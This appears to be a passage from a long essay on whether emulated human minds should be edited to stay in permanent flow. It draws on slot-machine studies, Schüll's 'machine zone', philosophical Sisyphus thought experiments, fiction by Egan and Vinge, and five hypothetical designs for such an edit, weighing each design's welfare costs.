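Dixon and colleagues recruited regular slot players in the lobby of a casino in Brantford, Ontario, and made sure to include many with gambling problems. They analysed results from 136 people, 39 of whom scored as problem gamblers on a standard nine-question test. Each person played 250 spins of each game. After each game, players answered five questions about flow, such as whether they had lost track of time or forgotten everything around them, and five about how happy and content they had felt.

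About 76% of them preferred the 20-line game. They also felt better while playing it, averaging 1.92 on a five-point scale of positive feeling, compared with 1.69 for the single-line game. The two games cost the same and paid back the same share, so players were not just choosing higher stakes or a better deal. The paper does not compare average flow in the two games.

Kruger and colleagues made that comparison with 110 players, who played 300 spins of each game. After every 50 spins, an experimenter asked whether they had been thinking about the game or about something else. Those who started with the multiline game had been thinking about it at an average of 4.3 of the 6 checks, compared with 3.3 for those who started with the single-line game. Average flow, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.42 in the multiline game and 1.32 in the single-line game, a barely statistically significant difference.

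Positive feeling was almost the same in both games (1.89 and 1.87), but negative feeling was lower in the multiline game (0.80 against 1.16). Part of that difference may come from the questionnaire, because two of its four questions about negative feeling asked whether people had been bored and whether they had thought about other things. The negative-feeling score therefore partly measured attention again.

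The next table gives the correlations between flow in the multiline game and other measures.

| Correlation of flow with | Dixon and colleagues | Kruger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of gambling problems | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Positive feeling | not reported | 0.62 |
| Negative feeling | not reported | −0.27 |

Both studies found that people with worse gambling problems were more absorbed, but their results on depression differed sharply. Kruger and colleagues suspect that their questions kept interrupting the players' flow, and that this most affected depressed players, who may seek long unbroken periods of flow. But they also describe a 2019 experiment by Dixon, Gutierrez and others that seems to have interrupted its players in the same way and still found a correlation of 0.46 with depression. The results may also differ because only 13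 of the 110 players in the later study were problem gamblers, and samples with few severe cases often show weaker correlations.

Of three studies from one laboratory, two linked dark flow to depression. But the Swedish twin studies found less depression among people who often experienced flow in general. Both findings could be right if some people go to casinos for an absorption they rarely find elsewhere.

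### The machine zone

People in these experiments played a few hundred spins with money from the researchers. *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) describes people who sat at machines for 15 hours or more and spent their own money. Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist, interviewed players and game designers in Las Vegas. The players wanted to reach a state they called the "zone".

Schüll's 2012 book, *Addiction by Design*, begins with Mollie, a hotel worker who spent entire pay cheques on two-day sessions of video poker and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. When Schüll asked whether she was hoping for a big win, Mollie laughed. She played to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters", which she compared to being in the eye of a storm.

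Another player, Sharon, said she would rather spend two hours gambling away a jackpot than stop and wait for her money. In the end she didn't look at the cards. She pressed the buttons quickly and watched her credits go up and down, and the choice and skill that first attracted her were "stripped away". Some Australian machines have an AutoPlay button that makes the game play itself. According to one designer, players in South Carolina got the same effect by jamming a toothpick into the play button.

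Csikszentmihalyi says people enjoy gambling because they believe in their own skill. Roulette players, for instance, invent elaborate systems for predicting the wheel. His explanation can't account for Sharon, who told Schüll that she no longer deluded herself that she was in control of anything. The informational theory may do a little better, because Sharon still cared how long her credits would last, which was uncertain.

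Her case and Mollie's also suggest that people can stay absorbed in a game after they stop learning from it. Mollie started playing video poker in the 1980s and was still playing in 1999, although she had long understood her chances. A laboratory game of 50 rounds could not have shown this. Good choices improve the odds in video poker, but a player who ignores the cards is not making those choices.

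The designers had learned to give such players what they wanted. Their industry measures success by "time on device". Replacing the handle with a button raised the possible rate of play from about 300 games an hour to 600, and experienced players reached 900. One company's video poker machine detected how fast a player was pressing and dealt the cards at a matching speed. The company also shortened its prize animations, because they interrupted its most dedicated customers.

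This is a working example of task tuning, but the designers tuned the machines to keep players playing and spending, whatever the effect on the players' welfare. An owner who judged an emulation's tasks only by how long they held its attention could also overlook its welfare.

These players were not typical. Anthropology Now's *Gambled Away* mentions that Schüll met one of them, Patsy, at a Gamblers Anonymous meeting, which someone who enjoyed an hour in the zone and then went home would have had no reason to attend.

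### Dependence on skilled flow

Csikszentmihalyi warned that almost any enjoyable activity can become addictive, so an owner might not prevent dependence by giving emulations worthwhile work. By addictive he meant that the activity stops being a choice and becomes a necessity that interferes with the rest of life. The self then becomes "captive of a certain kind of order" and will not cope with life's ambiguities. His examples include the chess champions Paul Morphy and Bobby Fischer, who withdrew from the world outside chess. The surgeons, the most promising example of flow in paid work, also described operating as addictive, "like taking heroin".

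Partington, Partington and Olivier (2009), in *The Dark Side of Flow*, found something similar in a sport that demands great skill. They interviewed 15 of the world's best big wave surfers, most of whom described elements of flow. One said that riding a big wave well is probably the most wonderful feeling a person can have, and an accomplishment that stays with the rider for life. But several also described what the researchers regard as symptoms of dependence. They needed bigger or faster waves to get the same feeling, and one said that "nothing is ever enough". Another felt almost depressed afterwards and thought only more surfing would help. This surfer also kept surfing with an injured rib, which took more than six months to heal.

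The researchers do not claim that flow caused the dependence. One surfer blamed his dependence on an unstable childhood and said he had taken drugs for the same reason. Some people may be prone to depend on whatever absorbs them. Still, these surfers became dependent despite having challenge, skill and growth.

An emulation in permanent flow would not suffer from withdrawal. But if it came to need stronger experiences, as the surfers did, its owner would have to keep making its work more intense or let the feeling fade.

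### Passive flow

Users of a short-video feed have even less to do than slot machine players, because they do not have to bet. As Thompson reports in *How ‘Zombie Flow’ Took Over Culture*, Shishi Wu proposed a theory of "passive flow" in her 2024 dissertation to explain why young people spend longer on these feeds than they intend. They scroll without a clear goal, become less aware of themselves and their bodies, and lose track of time. Wu thinks that addiction and weak self-control cannot fully explain this.

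Passive flow has some features of flow but lacks its goals and challenge, and perhaps its reward. Thompson quotes the author Brad Stulberg, who writes that people may feel relief or calm during such experiences and realise afterwards that they could have spent the time better. Thompson also says the feeds leave people drained and sad, but gives no measurements of how they feel. Regret is an uncertain guide to how an experience felt, because people can regret a pleasant afternoon if they had something important to do. An emulation that never left flow would have no chance to regret it.

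### If no money were at stake

Much of the harm in these cases happened away from the machine. Mollie lost her savings. Patsy ate with her husband and daughter only when they met in casinos, then hurried off to gamble. She often slept in her van in the car park. The test for problem gambling also includes questions about this kind of harm, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford or borrowed money to gamble. The correlation between flow and problem gambling therefore partly reflects the harm that comes from finding flow in a casino.

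An emulation absorbed in paid work would earn money instead of losing it, and if an owner copied it just for the job, it might have no family to neglect. That would leave the state itself, which players report feels good. Kruger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between flow and positive feeling, twice the 0.31 that Engeser and Baumann found between flow and happiness in daily life. The flow questions did not mention enjoyment, so their wording did not guarantee the result. However, the two figures are not strictly comparable, because Engeser and Baumann followed changes within each person, while Kruger and colleagues compared different people, some of whom may rate everything highly.

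Larche, Tran and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that even excessive video game play can have healthy effects for some people, and suggest that problems may depend on why people play.

The pleasure in the slot machine experiments was mild, though. On the scale Kruger and colleagues used, 1 means "slightly" and 2 means "moderately", so the average player was slightly to moderately absorbed and felt moderately good. We don't know whether the zone Mollie described feels better, because nobody measured her feelings while she was in it.

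An emulation in permanent flow might also neglect its life. Patsy called hers "a machine life" because even when she wasn't playing, all she wanted was to get back to the zone. Permanent flow would give an emulation a life like that by design. The emulation would avoid this harm only if the things Patsy missed out on would not have been good for it.

### Enjoyment or relief

Players may want the zone mainly because it shuts out painful thoughts. Dixon and colleagues suggest that depressed people tend to brood, and that a slot machine's frequent but unpredictable rewards interrupt the brooding. Some problem gamblers had told the researchers that they stopped thinking about the sadness in their lives only when immersed in slots. Lavoie and Main (2022) compare the appeal of flow in gambling to that of dissociation (a sense of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings), because both offer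 an escape from daily life.

Several findings fit this idea. In the 2017 study, people with more symptoms of depression were more likely to expect gambling to improve their mood or reduce stress (a correlation of 0.40), and people with that expectation experienced more flow (0.44). In the 2021 study, the multiline game reduced negative feelings without increasing positive ones. Players with worse gambling problems said they found it harder to keep their attention on the present in everyday life, but their minds did not wander significantly more than other players' during the multiline game.

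Other findings support enjoyment as a motive. Players in the 2017 study felt more positive during the multiline game, and relief alone might not lead them to call a game fun. The two motives can also coexist, perhaps in different players.

In both studies, though, people with worse gambling problems were more absorbed without enjoying themselves more. The correlations that Kruger and colleagues report make it possible to compare players who were equally absorbed. Gambling problems had correlations of 0.20 with flow and −0.04 with positive feeling, and flow had a correlation of 0.62 with positive feeling. The partial correlation between gambling problems and positive feeling, with flow held constant, is

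*r* = (−0.04 − 0.20 × 0.62) / √[(1 − 0.20²)(1 − 0.62²)] ≈ −0.21

Among equally absorbed players, those with worse gambling problems enjoyed the game slightly less. The people who depend most on being absorbed may get less pleasure from it than their absorption suggests.

Relief is still worth having, and ordinary flow provides it too. Csikszentmihalyi quotes a dancer who leaves her troubles at the studio door and says that dance is like therapy. But the value of relief depends on what it replaces. Suppose a player's mood is −3 in daily life and 0 in the zone. Entering the zone raises her mood by 3 points, but it would lower the mood of an emulation at +1 by a point. If players love the zone mainly for the relief, we can infer little from their enthusiasm about how the zone would suit the comfortable emulations that Hanson expects. It might relieve an emulation's distress, but it would also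 let the owner leave the cause of that distress in place.

### Costs that absorbed people miss

Absorption can also stop people noticing what is happening to them. In *Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks*, Murch, Chu and Clark (2017) had people respond to targets at the edge of their vision while they played slot machines. Among experienced players, those with more serious gambling problems missed more of the targets. Some of Schüll's interviewees missed more important things. Shelly had work the next day and meant to stop at about midnight, but she didn't notice the time until the sun was coming up. She also said that people can play when they are "totally numb and exhausted", because the machines take just enough attention to stop them thinking about anything else.

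The disguised losses are weaker evidence on this point. They suggest that cheerful feedback can mislead people about their results, but it might mislead them just as much outside flow. An owner could abuse an appraisal edit in a similar way, by making an emulation feel a small success whenever its work left it slightly worse off.

Some gamblers know that gambling is harming them but keep doing it. Interviewees in the Swedish study *I want control and I imagine I have it* described shouting at themselves while they gambled and feeling torn between competing inner voices. Their "bubble" sounds much less peaceful than Mollie's zone. According to the study, Schüll also found that part of a player's mind can remain "sharp and aware" but unable to act. An emulation might likewise know that its situation was bad but be unable to stop working.

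Regular breaks might help with both problems. *SAFESLOT* (di Palma, Bellezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which about 200 students will play a slot machine in virtual reality. One group will play without interruption, another will have plain breaks, and a third will stop to answer questions about their craving and their chances of winning. The researchers expect the questions to reduce craving more than plain breaks do. The spins will total less than eight minutes, so the experiment can't show the effects of years of play. But if the researchers are right, an owner who wanted to protect an emulation would have to give it time to think about its work as well as time away from it.

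## Thought experiments about workers made to love their task

In studies of gamblers, it is hard to separate absorption from the losses that come with it. Philosophers and novelists can leave out those losses, and they have imagined workers whom someone has altered to love a task permanently. We can't learn from these stories how an edit would affect a real mind, but they can help us find out what people would still object to if the edit worked.

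### Sisyphus and the substance in his veins

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and every time it reaches the top, it rolls back down. In *The Meaning of Life* (1967), the philosopher Richard Taylor takes this as a perfect picture of a meaningless life. He thinks the work would be just as pointless if the stone were a pebble, so the trouble isn't pain or effort. He thinks the work would have a point if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple.

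Taylor then imagines that the gods, out of what he calls perverse mercy, put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want to roll stones. His punishment and its result stay the same, but he now feels as if the gods have let him into heaven.

Taylor says at first that making Sisyphus love rolling stones adds no meaning to his life. He reconsiders when he returns to the case where Sisyphus uses the stones to build a temple. Once the temple was finished, Sisyphus would have nothing to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls a picture of infinite boredom. He argues that a bird that flies across the globe every year would not be better off in a cage with plenty of food, because flying is what matters to it. Taylor concludes that the meaning of life comes "from within us", and that the drugged Sisyphus may have the only kind worth wanting.

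The temple is a weak argument for this, because Sisyphus could build another. Taylor himself writes that what counts is being able to begin a new task or castle, and Sisyphus never begins anything new.

### What Wolf thinks is missing

The philosopher Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), grants that the drugged Sisyphus is satisfied but thinks his life still lacks meaning. In her view, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and although Sisyphus loves what he is doing, it is not worth loving.

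Wolf also asks how anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling, and she can think of only two ways. The substance might delude Sisyphus into seeing something in the task that isn't there, or it might dull his intelligence and imagination so that he no longer notices that the task is futile or thinks of better things to do. Either way, he is worse off in at least one respect, however much better he feels. She leaves open whether he is worse off overall, and adds that it would be better still not to be Sisyphus at all.

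An emulated worker differs from Sisyphus because somebody wants the work done. But Wolf doubts that usefulness is enough to make a life meaningful. In her example, the rolling stone happens to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. If Sisyphus doesn't know or care about the town, she sees no reason to call his life more meaningful. A surgeon can love operating and also want the patient to recover. If an edit made an emulated surgeon love operating but stop caring about the patient, Wolf would presumably find its life no more meaningful than that of Sisyphus.

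Taylor and Wolf also describe Sisyphus differently. Taylor's Sisyphus has an obsession that each climb relieves only for a moment. He is restless as soon as the stone reaches the top, which sounds like the surfer who said nothing was ever enough. Wolf's Sisyphus loves his work and feels fulfilled by it. Wolf's version is the better test of permanent flow, because an edit that made a worker crave a task without enjoying it would be easy to condemn.

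The lectures were later published as *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2010), with comments by other scholars. Two of them argue that Wolf does not need objective value to explain what is wrong with such lives. Another of Wolf's examples is a woman who lives for her pet goldfish. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly replies that no normal adult could be fully satisfied this way. The woman would miss close relationships and the pleasure of getting better at something, so we suspect that she is depressed or deceiving herself. Arpaly thinks that a child with a serious learning disability might find fulfilment in keeping a goldfish, because the task would stretch his abilities and bring him praise and company.

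The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes a similar point using flow, which he calls a kind of deep interest rather than meaning. He describes a student who began riding horses for fun, studied their history and made most of her close friends through riding. Over many years, her interest grew into what Csikszentmihalyi and a colleague call vital engagement, which combines flow with meaning. Haidt doubts that racing lawn mowers could engage anyone in this way.

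Wolf answers that these accounts make meaning depend on satisfying human nature, and she asks what is so good about that. Her question is harder to avoid when minds can be edited, because an engineer who could make Sisyphus love stones might also remove his need for friends and learning. Arpaly's reasons for pitying him would then no longer apply, though many people would find the second edit more disturbing than the first.

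### Would Sisyphus be in flow?

A happy Sisyphus need not be in flow. He has a clear goal and can always see how he is doing, but the stone never gets heavier and he has had forever to practise. Csikszentmihalyi, who thinks that enjoyment depends on growth, would expect him to get bored. The informational theory also predicts no flow, because in Taylor's story the stone always reaches the top and always rolls back. The result of each climb is therefore certain, and the mutual information is zero bits.

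Wolf's two possibilities would each restore some uncertainty. If Sisyphus were deluded, he might think that the stone could stay up this time. If he were dull enough, he might forget how the last climb ended. But he could also race against himself, as Rico Medellin did on the assembly line, without being deluded or dull. If his times vary at random around a steady average, trying to beat that average would give him an even chance, and so 1 bit of uncertainty, on every climb for ever. An all-time record would be a poor target, because after 1,000 climbs his chance of setting one is only about 1 in 1,000, which gives roughly 0.01 bits.

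So under the informational theory, Sisyphus could be in flow forever, as long as he cares about his times. But if people must keep learning to stay absorbed, as the game with the gnomes suggested, even the races would eventually bore him. Taylor's story can't settle this, because the substance makes Sisyphus want to roll stones whether or not the task would hold his attention.

### Peer and the Focused

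Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), is an uploaded human mind who edits himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) quotes a passage in which Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before this he wrote over 300 comic operas, spent 67 years studying the brain and proved new results in group theory. Software he calls his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals, and he knows it will probably do so again before he reaches his target.

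In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a society called the Emergents infects its captives with a brain virus, which technicians control to make each captive obsessed with one speciality. These people, called the Focused, do brilliant work but neglect almost everything else, including themselves. One of them, a linguist named Trixia Bonsol, barely notices the man who loves her except as an interruption. Technicians can sometimes reverse the process.

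| | Sisyphus | Peer | The Focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the edit? | The gods who condemned him | Peer himself | Their captors |
| Does the task change? | No | Yes, at random intervals | The problems change but the speciality doesn't |
| Is there a way out? | No | Yes, if he wants one | Only if their captors allow it |
| Does anyone else benefit? | No | No | Yes, their captors |

Peer is a difficult case for Wolf. He isn't deluded about where his passion came from or how long it will last, and he isn't stupid, since he can prove theorems. Wolf could reply that someone who has composed 300 operas should be able to imagine something more satisfying than making table legs, so the edit has temporarily narrowed his imagination.

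Peer's freedom to stop carving is also less useful than it looks, because his exoself decides what he finds interesting. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that nobody forces him to carve and that he could do something else if he found it interesting, but he has no wish to stop. A worker in permanent flow with a legal right to quit might be in the same position. The Focused endorse their work but did not choose it and cannot leave, so it may be voluntary in only one of the word's four senses.

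Of the three examples, the Focused probably come closest to the usual conditions for flow, because they use great skill on hard problems that keep changing. Yet they are also the clearest victims. Challenging work does not make their situation acceptable, even if it would make an edit more likely to produce flow. The novel is a poor test of whether happiness would make it acceptable, because the Focused seem more driven than happy.

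### Yudkowsky on novelty and difficulty

Yudkowsky finds the passage about Peer "utterly horrifying". He argues that if Peer is willing to rewrite himself to love carving, he might as well rewrite himself to love noughts and crosses, or to lie on a pillow having endless orgasms. Peer also learns nothing from the 162,329th table leg that he hadn't learned from the others, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

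Rico enjoyed far more repetitions than that, so the number of repetitions alone can't be the problem. But Rico was getting faster, and Yudkowsky's theory is that fun comes largely from learning. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time can discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second cube is less exciting because the person already has those ideas, which is how learning "uses up fun", in Yudkowsky's words.

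This seems to mean that clever minds will run out of fun first. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer could solve his problem by becoming so stupid that every table leg was a new challenge, which is much like Wolf's second possibility. His serious answer is that learning also brings new problems within reach. A chimpanzee gets no fun from a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand one. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size *N*, as 2^*N*. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as *N*², doubling a mind's size would quadruple them, and he thinks that would be far more than anyone could use before wanting to grow again.

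Yudkowsky also looks for a supply that could never run out, and suggests the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. No single method can find the answer for every size, so larger machines may keep requiring new ideas. When he wrote, mathematicians believed the answer for five states was 47,176,870 steps, but they did not prove it until 2024. He calls the example suggestive rather than conclusive, and can see why someone might not want to spend eternity on the problem.

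In a companion essay, he argues that enjoyment should also involve real difficulty. A computer game is artificial work, but if players wanted only the gold and points, designers could replace the game with a screen announcing that they had won. He makes an exception for goals such as curing cancer, where anyone offered the cure should take it and forget about the pleasure of the search. But people can finish such goals, so he thinks a lasting purpose in life has to come from activities that are good to pursue. In a race, for example, he thinks it matters that the other runners are real, that the runner uses her own skill and that nobody has arranged for her to win.

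This last condition would rule out secretly fixing the results to keep a worker absorbed, as the researchers largely did in the tile game. An owner would come closer to meeting it by choosing problems of the right difficulty and leaving the outcome to the worker.

Several commenters think Yudkowsky underestimates how interesting carving table legs can be. One commenter imagines developing a complete theory of table legs and then finding something crawling in the 89,402nd. Another says a craftsman can pursue perfection forever, and a third knows a mathematics professor who has made many bows and still enjoys making them. These replies defend woodwork well, but if carving is that interesting, Peer had less need of an edit to enjoy it.

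Other commenters accept that the carving is repetitive but deny that this is bad. One argues that Peer gets the greatest possible satisfaction from carving if he has wired himself to, and that nothing Yudkowsky proposes is more meaningful. Another can't see why solving one more irrelevant mathematical problem is better than making one more table leg. A third asks whether someone who had edited out boredom would need fun at all.

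That question separates two claims in Yudkowsky's argument. He may well be right that people stop enjoying an activity once they have nothing left to learn from it, but an edit could change this. He also thinks that enjoyment without learning is a poor use of a human mind, and no edit to Peer's feelings could answer that objection. But this is a judgement about what makes a life good, and it gives no reason to expect that Peer will stop enjoying himself.

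### Absorbing activity in *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a future in which no practical purpose requires human effort and people can reshape human nature as they like. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that even exercise and study would be unnecessary, because tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept and brain editing could add knowledge directly.

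Bostrom is optimistic about such lives, partly because people could still do absorbing things. Artificial intelligence could design challenges that used all their enhanced abilities. He calls this artificial purpose. He also values activities that people find rewarding, whether or not they are useful. Daniel S. Smith, a blogger for The Times of Israel, mentions Bostrom's example of a friend who never seems bored, writes papers on many topics and goes to all kinds of conferences.

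The friend avoids boredom by finding many things interesting, while Peer avoids it by having software that makes one thing interesting at a time. Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which an edit could remove, from whether a life is in fact boring. Giving an emulation the friend's curiosity would change how it responded to the world, whereas simply deleting its boredom would remove a signal that it had stopped learning. *Against Against Boredom*, a reply to someone who had suggested such a deletion, offers a toy moral theory called "experience maximizing hedonism" to explain why it might be wrong. The theory is a form of hedonism, so even some hedonists might have a reason to keep boredom.

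Hammerton reports that Bostrom also considers the theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. People in Bostrom's utopia could not do this, because machines would do everything better. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh rich experiences against a loss of meaning, which we would need to know to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

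Unlike the people in Bostrom's utopia, emulated workers would do work that somebody needed, so an emulated surgeon in flow could be absorbed in the work and also have a real purpose. But the surgeon might not be able to stop, while people in the utopia could quit an artificial challenge whenever they liked.

### Testing the unease

Suppose that every hour of an edited worker's life felt as good as a climber's best hour. Wolf would still object, since she already assumes that Sisyphus's life feels as good to him as a life can. Some of Peer's defenders would not object. They may disagree partly because some people don't really accept that the worker feels this good, and anyone who pictures the worker as secretly bored is judging a different case. Yudkowsky writes that he could see himself carving one table leg, maybe, but he is imagining doing it with his own unedited mind. Arpaly openly refuses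 to believe in the contented goldfish owner.

The unease may also come from dislike of the editor. To test for this, we can imagine that Sisyphus instead ate a mushroom growing on the hill, and that it had the same effect on his mind as the substance. Nobody intended this or gains from it. If his situation now seems less disturbing, part of the original unease was about the gods.

The same test can be applied to the Focused. Suppose a mathematician chose to be Focused for one year to finish a proof, with a guarantee that the technicians would then reverse it, and enjoyed the year. Her friends might miss her, but few people would call her a slave. This suggests that captivity causes most of the horror in Vinge's novel. But captivity can't explain Yudkowsky's reaction to Peer, who has no captor, or why another commenter, who likes the idea of people whittling in utopia, is disturbed that Peer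 changed what he wanted.

If Sisyphus had to roll the stone anyway, it would be cruel to remove the substance that made him happy and leave him hating every climb. So the edit seems good for him when the task is unavoidable. But the gods made it unavoidable. Similarly, an owner may be right that emulations are better off loving dull work than hating it, but the owner may also be the reason they have to do it.

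A fairer comparison gives Sisyphus equal pleasure in two lives. In one he rolls the stone alone for ever, and in the other he builds temples with friends, gets better at it and understands what he is doing. Most people choosing for someone they loved would probably pick the temples, which suggests that they care about more than how a life feels. A hedonist could reply that the temples also please other people, and that friends and skills would be useful if the substance ever wore off. Even without those advantages, the choice would show only that people prefer the richer life when both are equally pleasant. It would not show how much of Sisyphus's pleasure they would give up for it.

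## Five ways to build the edit, and what each keeps

An engineer building the edit would have to change something specific in the mind, whereas philosophers can stipulate what Sisyphus feels. Suppose the mind is an emulated tax examiner who checks returns for errors. In its first months it was often unsure whether it had understood a return, and the work absorbed it for hours. Now it gets 99% of them right, so according to the informational theory each result carries less than a tenth of a bit of information. It still does the job well, but its attention wanders and it wishes it were doing something else, so its owner wants to restore the flow.

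### Changing the returns

With task tuning, the owner sends the examiner harder returns, perhaps from companies that trade in several countries. Stewart Donaldson does something similar for human executives, rearranging their calendars to give them uninterrupted time, group related topics and keep meetings from breaking up their deepest work (Claremont Graduate University, 2026).

This design keeps the most. The challenge and variety are real, and the examiner's beliefs about its work stay accurate. It can choose how to check each return, though not which returns it gets.

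The trouble is that there are too few hard tax returns. Suppose one return in 20 is hard enough to absorb an expert. An office of 20 examiners could give all the hard returns to one examiner, but the other 19 would then have only easy ones. The owner could hand the easy returns to simpler software, or mix in invented returns with well-hidden errors. An examiner that wasn't told about the invented returns would have false beliefs about part of its job. Examiners would also make more mistakes on harder returns, and some of those mistakes would cost taxpayers money.

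People notice when task tuning fails, because the examiner slows down, gets careless with simple returns or asks for a transfer. Its complaints are easy to interpret because nobody has altered the mind making them.

### Changing how the returns seem

An appraisal edit could make the examiner expect to be wrong about half the time, but the examiner would soon see from its results that this was wrong. A correct result is 1.98 times (0.99/0.5) as likely if the examiner is right 99% of the time as it is if the examiner is right half the time. Ten correct results in a row are about 930 times (1.98^10) as likely. So an examiner that began the day thinking the odds were 1,000 to 1 against its being an expert could think them about even after ten correct returns. The engineer would have to keep restoring the doubt or stop the examiner from learning how well it was doing.

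Either way, the work only seems challenging, and the examiner has a false belief about itself. It would probably check everything twice and send easy cases to a supervisor. An outsider could detect the edit by asking the examiner how confident it was about each return, because it would say 50% and be right 99% of the time.

The owner could instead make every return seem extremely important, a belief the results would contradict less plainly. In Engeser and Baumann's pager study, though, higher stakes at work were associated with more absorption but not more happiness. This failure would be harder to spot, because an examiner who worried about every decimal place would look conscientious, and its supervisor might praise it.

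### Holding the brain state

With a state clamp, the examiner could know that a return was trivial and still be engrossed in it. The edit adds no challenge or variety. It need not give the examiner false beliefs about the work, but the examiner could no longer use its interest to judge whether the work was worth its attention. The examiner might also be less able to give up on a task, which would leave it with less choice.

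Donaldson warns that the phrase "flow on demand" can point people towards what he calls junk flow, easy activities used to reduce anxiety. A clamp would be literal flow on demand. If the engineer had clamped something that merely accompanies flow, the examiner might not be in flow, and the engineer could not tell from the instruments, because the clamp would hold the reading in place. The signs would be in the examiner's behaviour. It might keep rechecking a finished return, or ignore a message that the tax rules had changed that morning.

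Finding the right setting could also harm many minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects most experiments in altering emulation software to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. He adds that such research would be feasible only if experimenters could delete the failed emulations and reuse the hardware.

### Changing the examiner's temperament

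A trait edit would make the examiner more easily absorbed in general. The edited examiner might look for patterns in the mistakes people make, or invent a quicker way to check a form, as Rico Medellin worked out his own routine on the assembly line. It would find real challenges for itself, and its beliefs about the job could stay accurate. It would still get bored sometimes, so this is the least permanent of the five designs.

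This edit could fail if the job left no room for invention. It could also fail for the owner if the examiner happily spent an afternoon tracing a three-dollar discrepancy. The failure that matters most for welfare might be hard to notice, because an edited examiner might work cheerfully in conditions it ought to object to. In Moneta's pilot study, people who were often in flow stayed engaged even when their managers did little to support their autonomy.

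Because a trait edit is meant to last, the examiner's permission seems especially important. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a fictional terms of use for an emulation named LoadBear, requires users to get his permission before they edit him, or to have a recognised third party verify that the edit is legally necessary. It assures them that permission will usually be easy to get, because he wants to be run at least as much as they want to run him. An examiner who expected its owner to replace it if it stayed bored would probably agree too.

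### Starting every shift from the same morning

Commenters on *Does life flow towards flow?* only sketched snapshot restart, but Shulman describes it in more detail. The operator saves the emulation at regular intervals and finds the saved state in which it works best. Whenever a short task comes in, the operator starts a copy from that state, deletes the copy when the task is done, and gives the hardware to the next one. If a job needs preparation, the operator takes a new snapshot once the emulation has learned what it needs. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, because people lose so much working time to tiredness, distraction, boredom and sleep.

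The owner would have many moments to choose from. According to Hanson's chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, emulations can afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time, or at least 96 in an eight-hour shift. The choice matters a great deal because every later copy will begin in the mood of the chosen moment.

If the owner saves the examiner on the morning after a good holiday, restarting from that save prevents boredom by removing the memory of repetition. Each copy remembers the holiday but not the 500 shifts that other copies have worked since. Its interest may be fading by evening, but each copy works for only one day.

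However, the examiner was bored because it remembered thousands of similar returns and nearly always knew the answer. Restarting stops the memories from building up but leaves the skill, which is part of the saved file. If the owner saves the examiner as an expert, each restart produces a rested examiner who still finds the work easy. Saving it earlier in its career would make it less sure of the answers and lead to more mistakes.

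A cleverer owner might save the emulation on the day it begins a new kind of return. Every copy could then spend its shift getting better at something, as the players did with the red gnome, and the owner would discard the improvement each night. This would satisfy even the theory that people must keep learning to stay absorbed, but it would be wasteful if the owner needed the skill.

The great advantage of restarting over the other designs is that each copy of the examiner would spend only a few hours in flow, which people already manage. Nobody knows what years of unbroken flow would do to a mind. Burnout also could not build up across shifts, because no copy would have worked the earlier ones.

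The examiner's beliefs stay accurate only if the owner tells it that it is a copy. Otherwise it will think today is the first morning after the holiday and may make plans for the weekend. But learning that it is the 501st copy to have this morning might ruin the mood the owner wanted to preserve.

A failed restart would show the same problems every day. Every copy would make the same kinds of mistake and ask the same questions about any rule that had changed since the snapshot. If the examiner found the work unbearable by three in the afternoon, so would each later copy, even though it started the day cheerful. No copy would remember earlier complaints, so somebody else would have to keep a record of them.

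### Short-lived copies and how to count their welfare

Hanson expects such copies to be normal, and calls them "spurs" in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*. A spur does a task lasting several hours and then either ends or retires to a much slower speed, and at any one time most emulations are spurs. He thinks they would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" He also expects most of them to remember plenty of recent leisure, which is partly why he thinks being an emulation would seem good to most emulations.

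Those memories could be genuine and still give a false picture of how most of the time went. Suppose the examiner's holiday had 40 waking hours, worth +3 each on a scale where 0 is neutral. The owner then runs 1,000 copies for eight hours each on unpleasant work, worth −1 an hour. At the end of its shift, each copy remembers 48 hours with an average of +2.3, so it can truthfully say it has had a good week. But the holiday happened only once, so the average over all 8,040 hours actually lived is −0.98.

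Suppose instead that the edit works and every shift is worth +2 an hour. Someone who adds up welfare shift by shift will count 1,000 good days, even though nobody remembers more than one of them. By this count, snapshot restart could be the best of the five designs.

If we instead count each copy as a separate individual, there are 1,000 individuals. Each has one good day of its own and memories of a longer life, and each loses whatever it hoped to do next. If ending harms a copy more than eight hours of flow benefit it, every extra shift makes things worse.

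Someone might also count all the copies as one continuing life. Then the examiner has spent nearly three years of daily shifts in a pleasant mood without keeping a skill, a friendship or a finished project from any of them. A hedonist would not object, but Csikszentmihalyi, who thinks flow should leave people with more complex selves, would presumably say that most of the benefit was lost.

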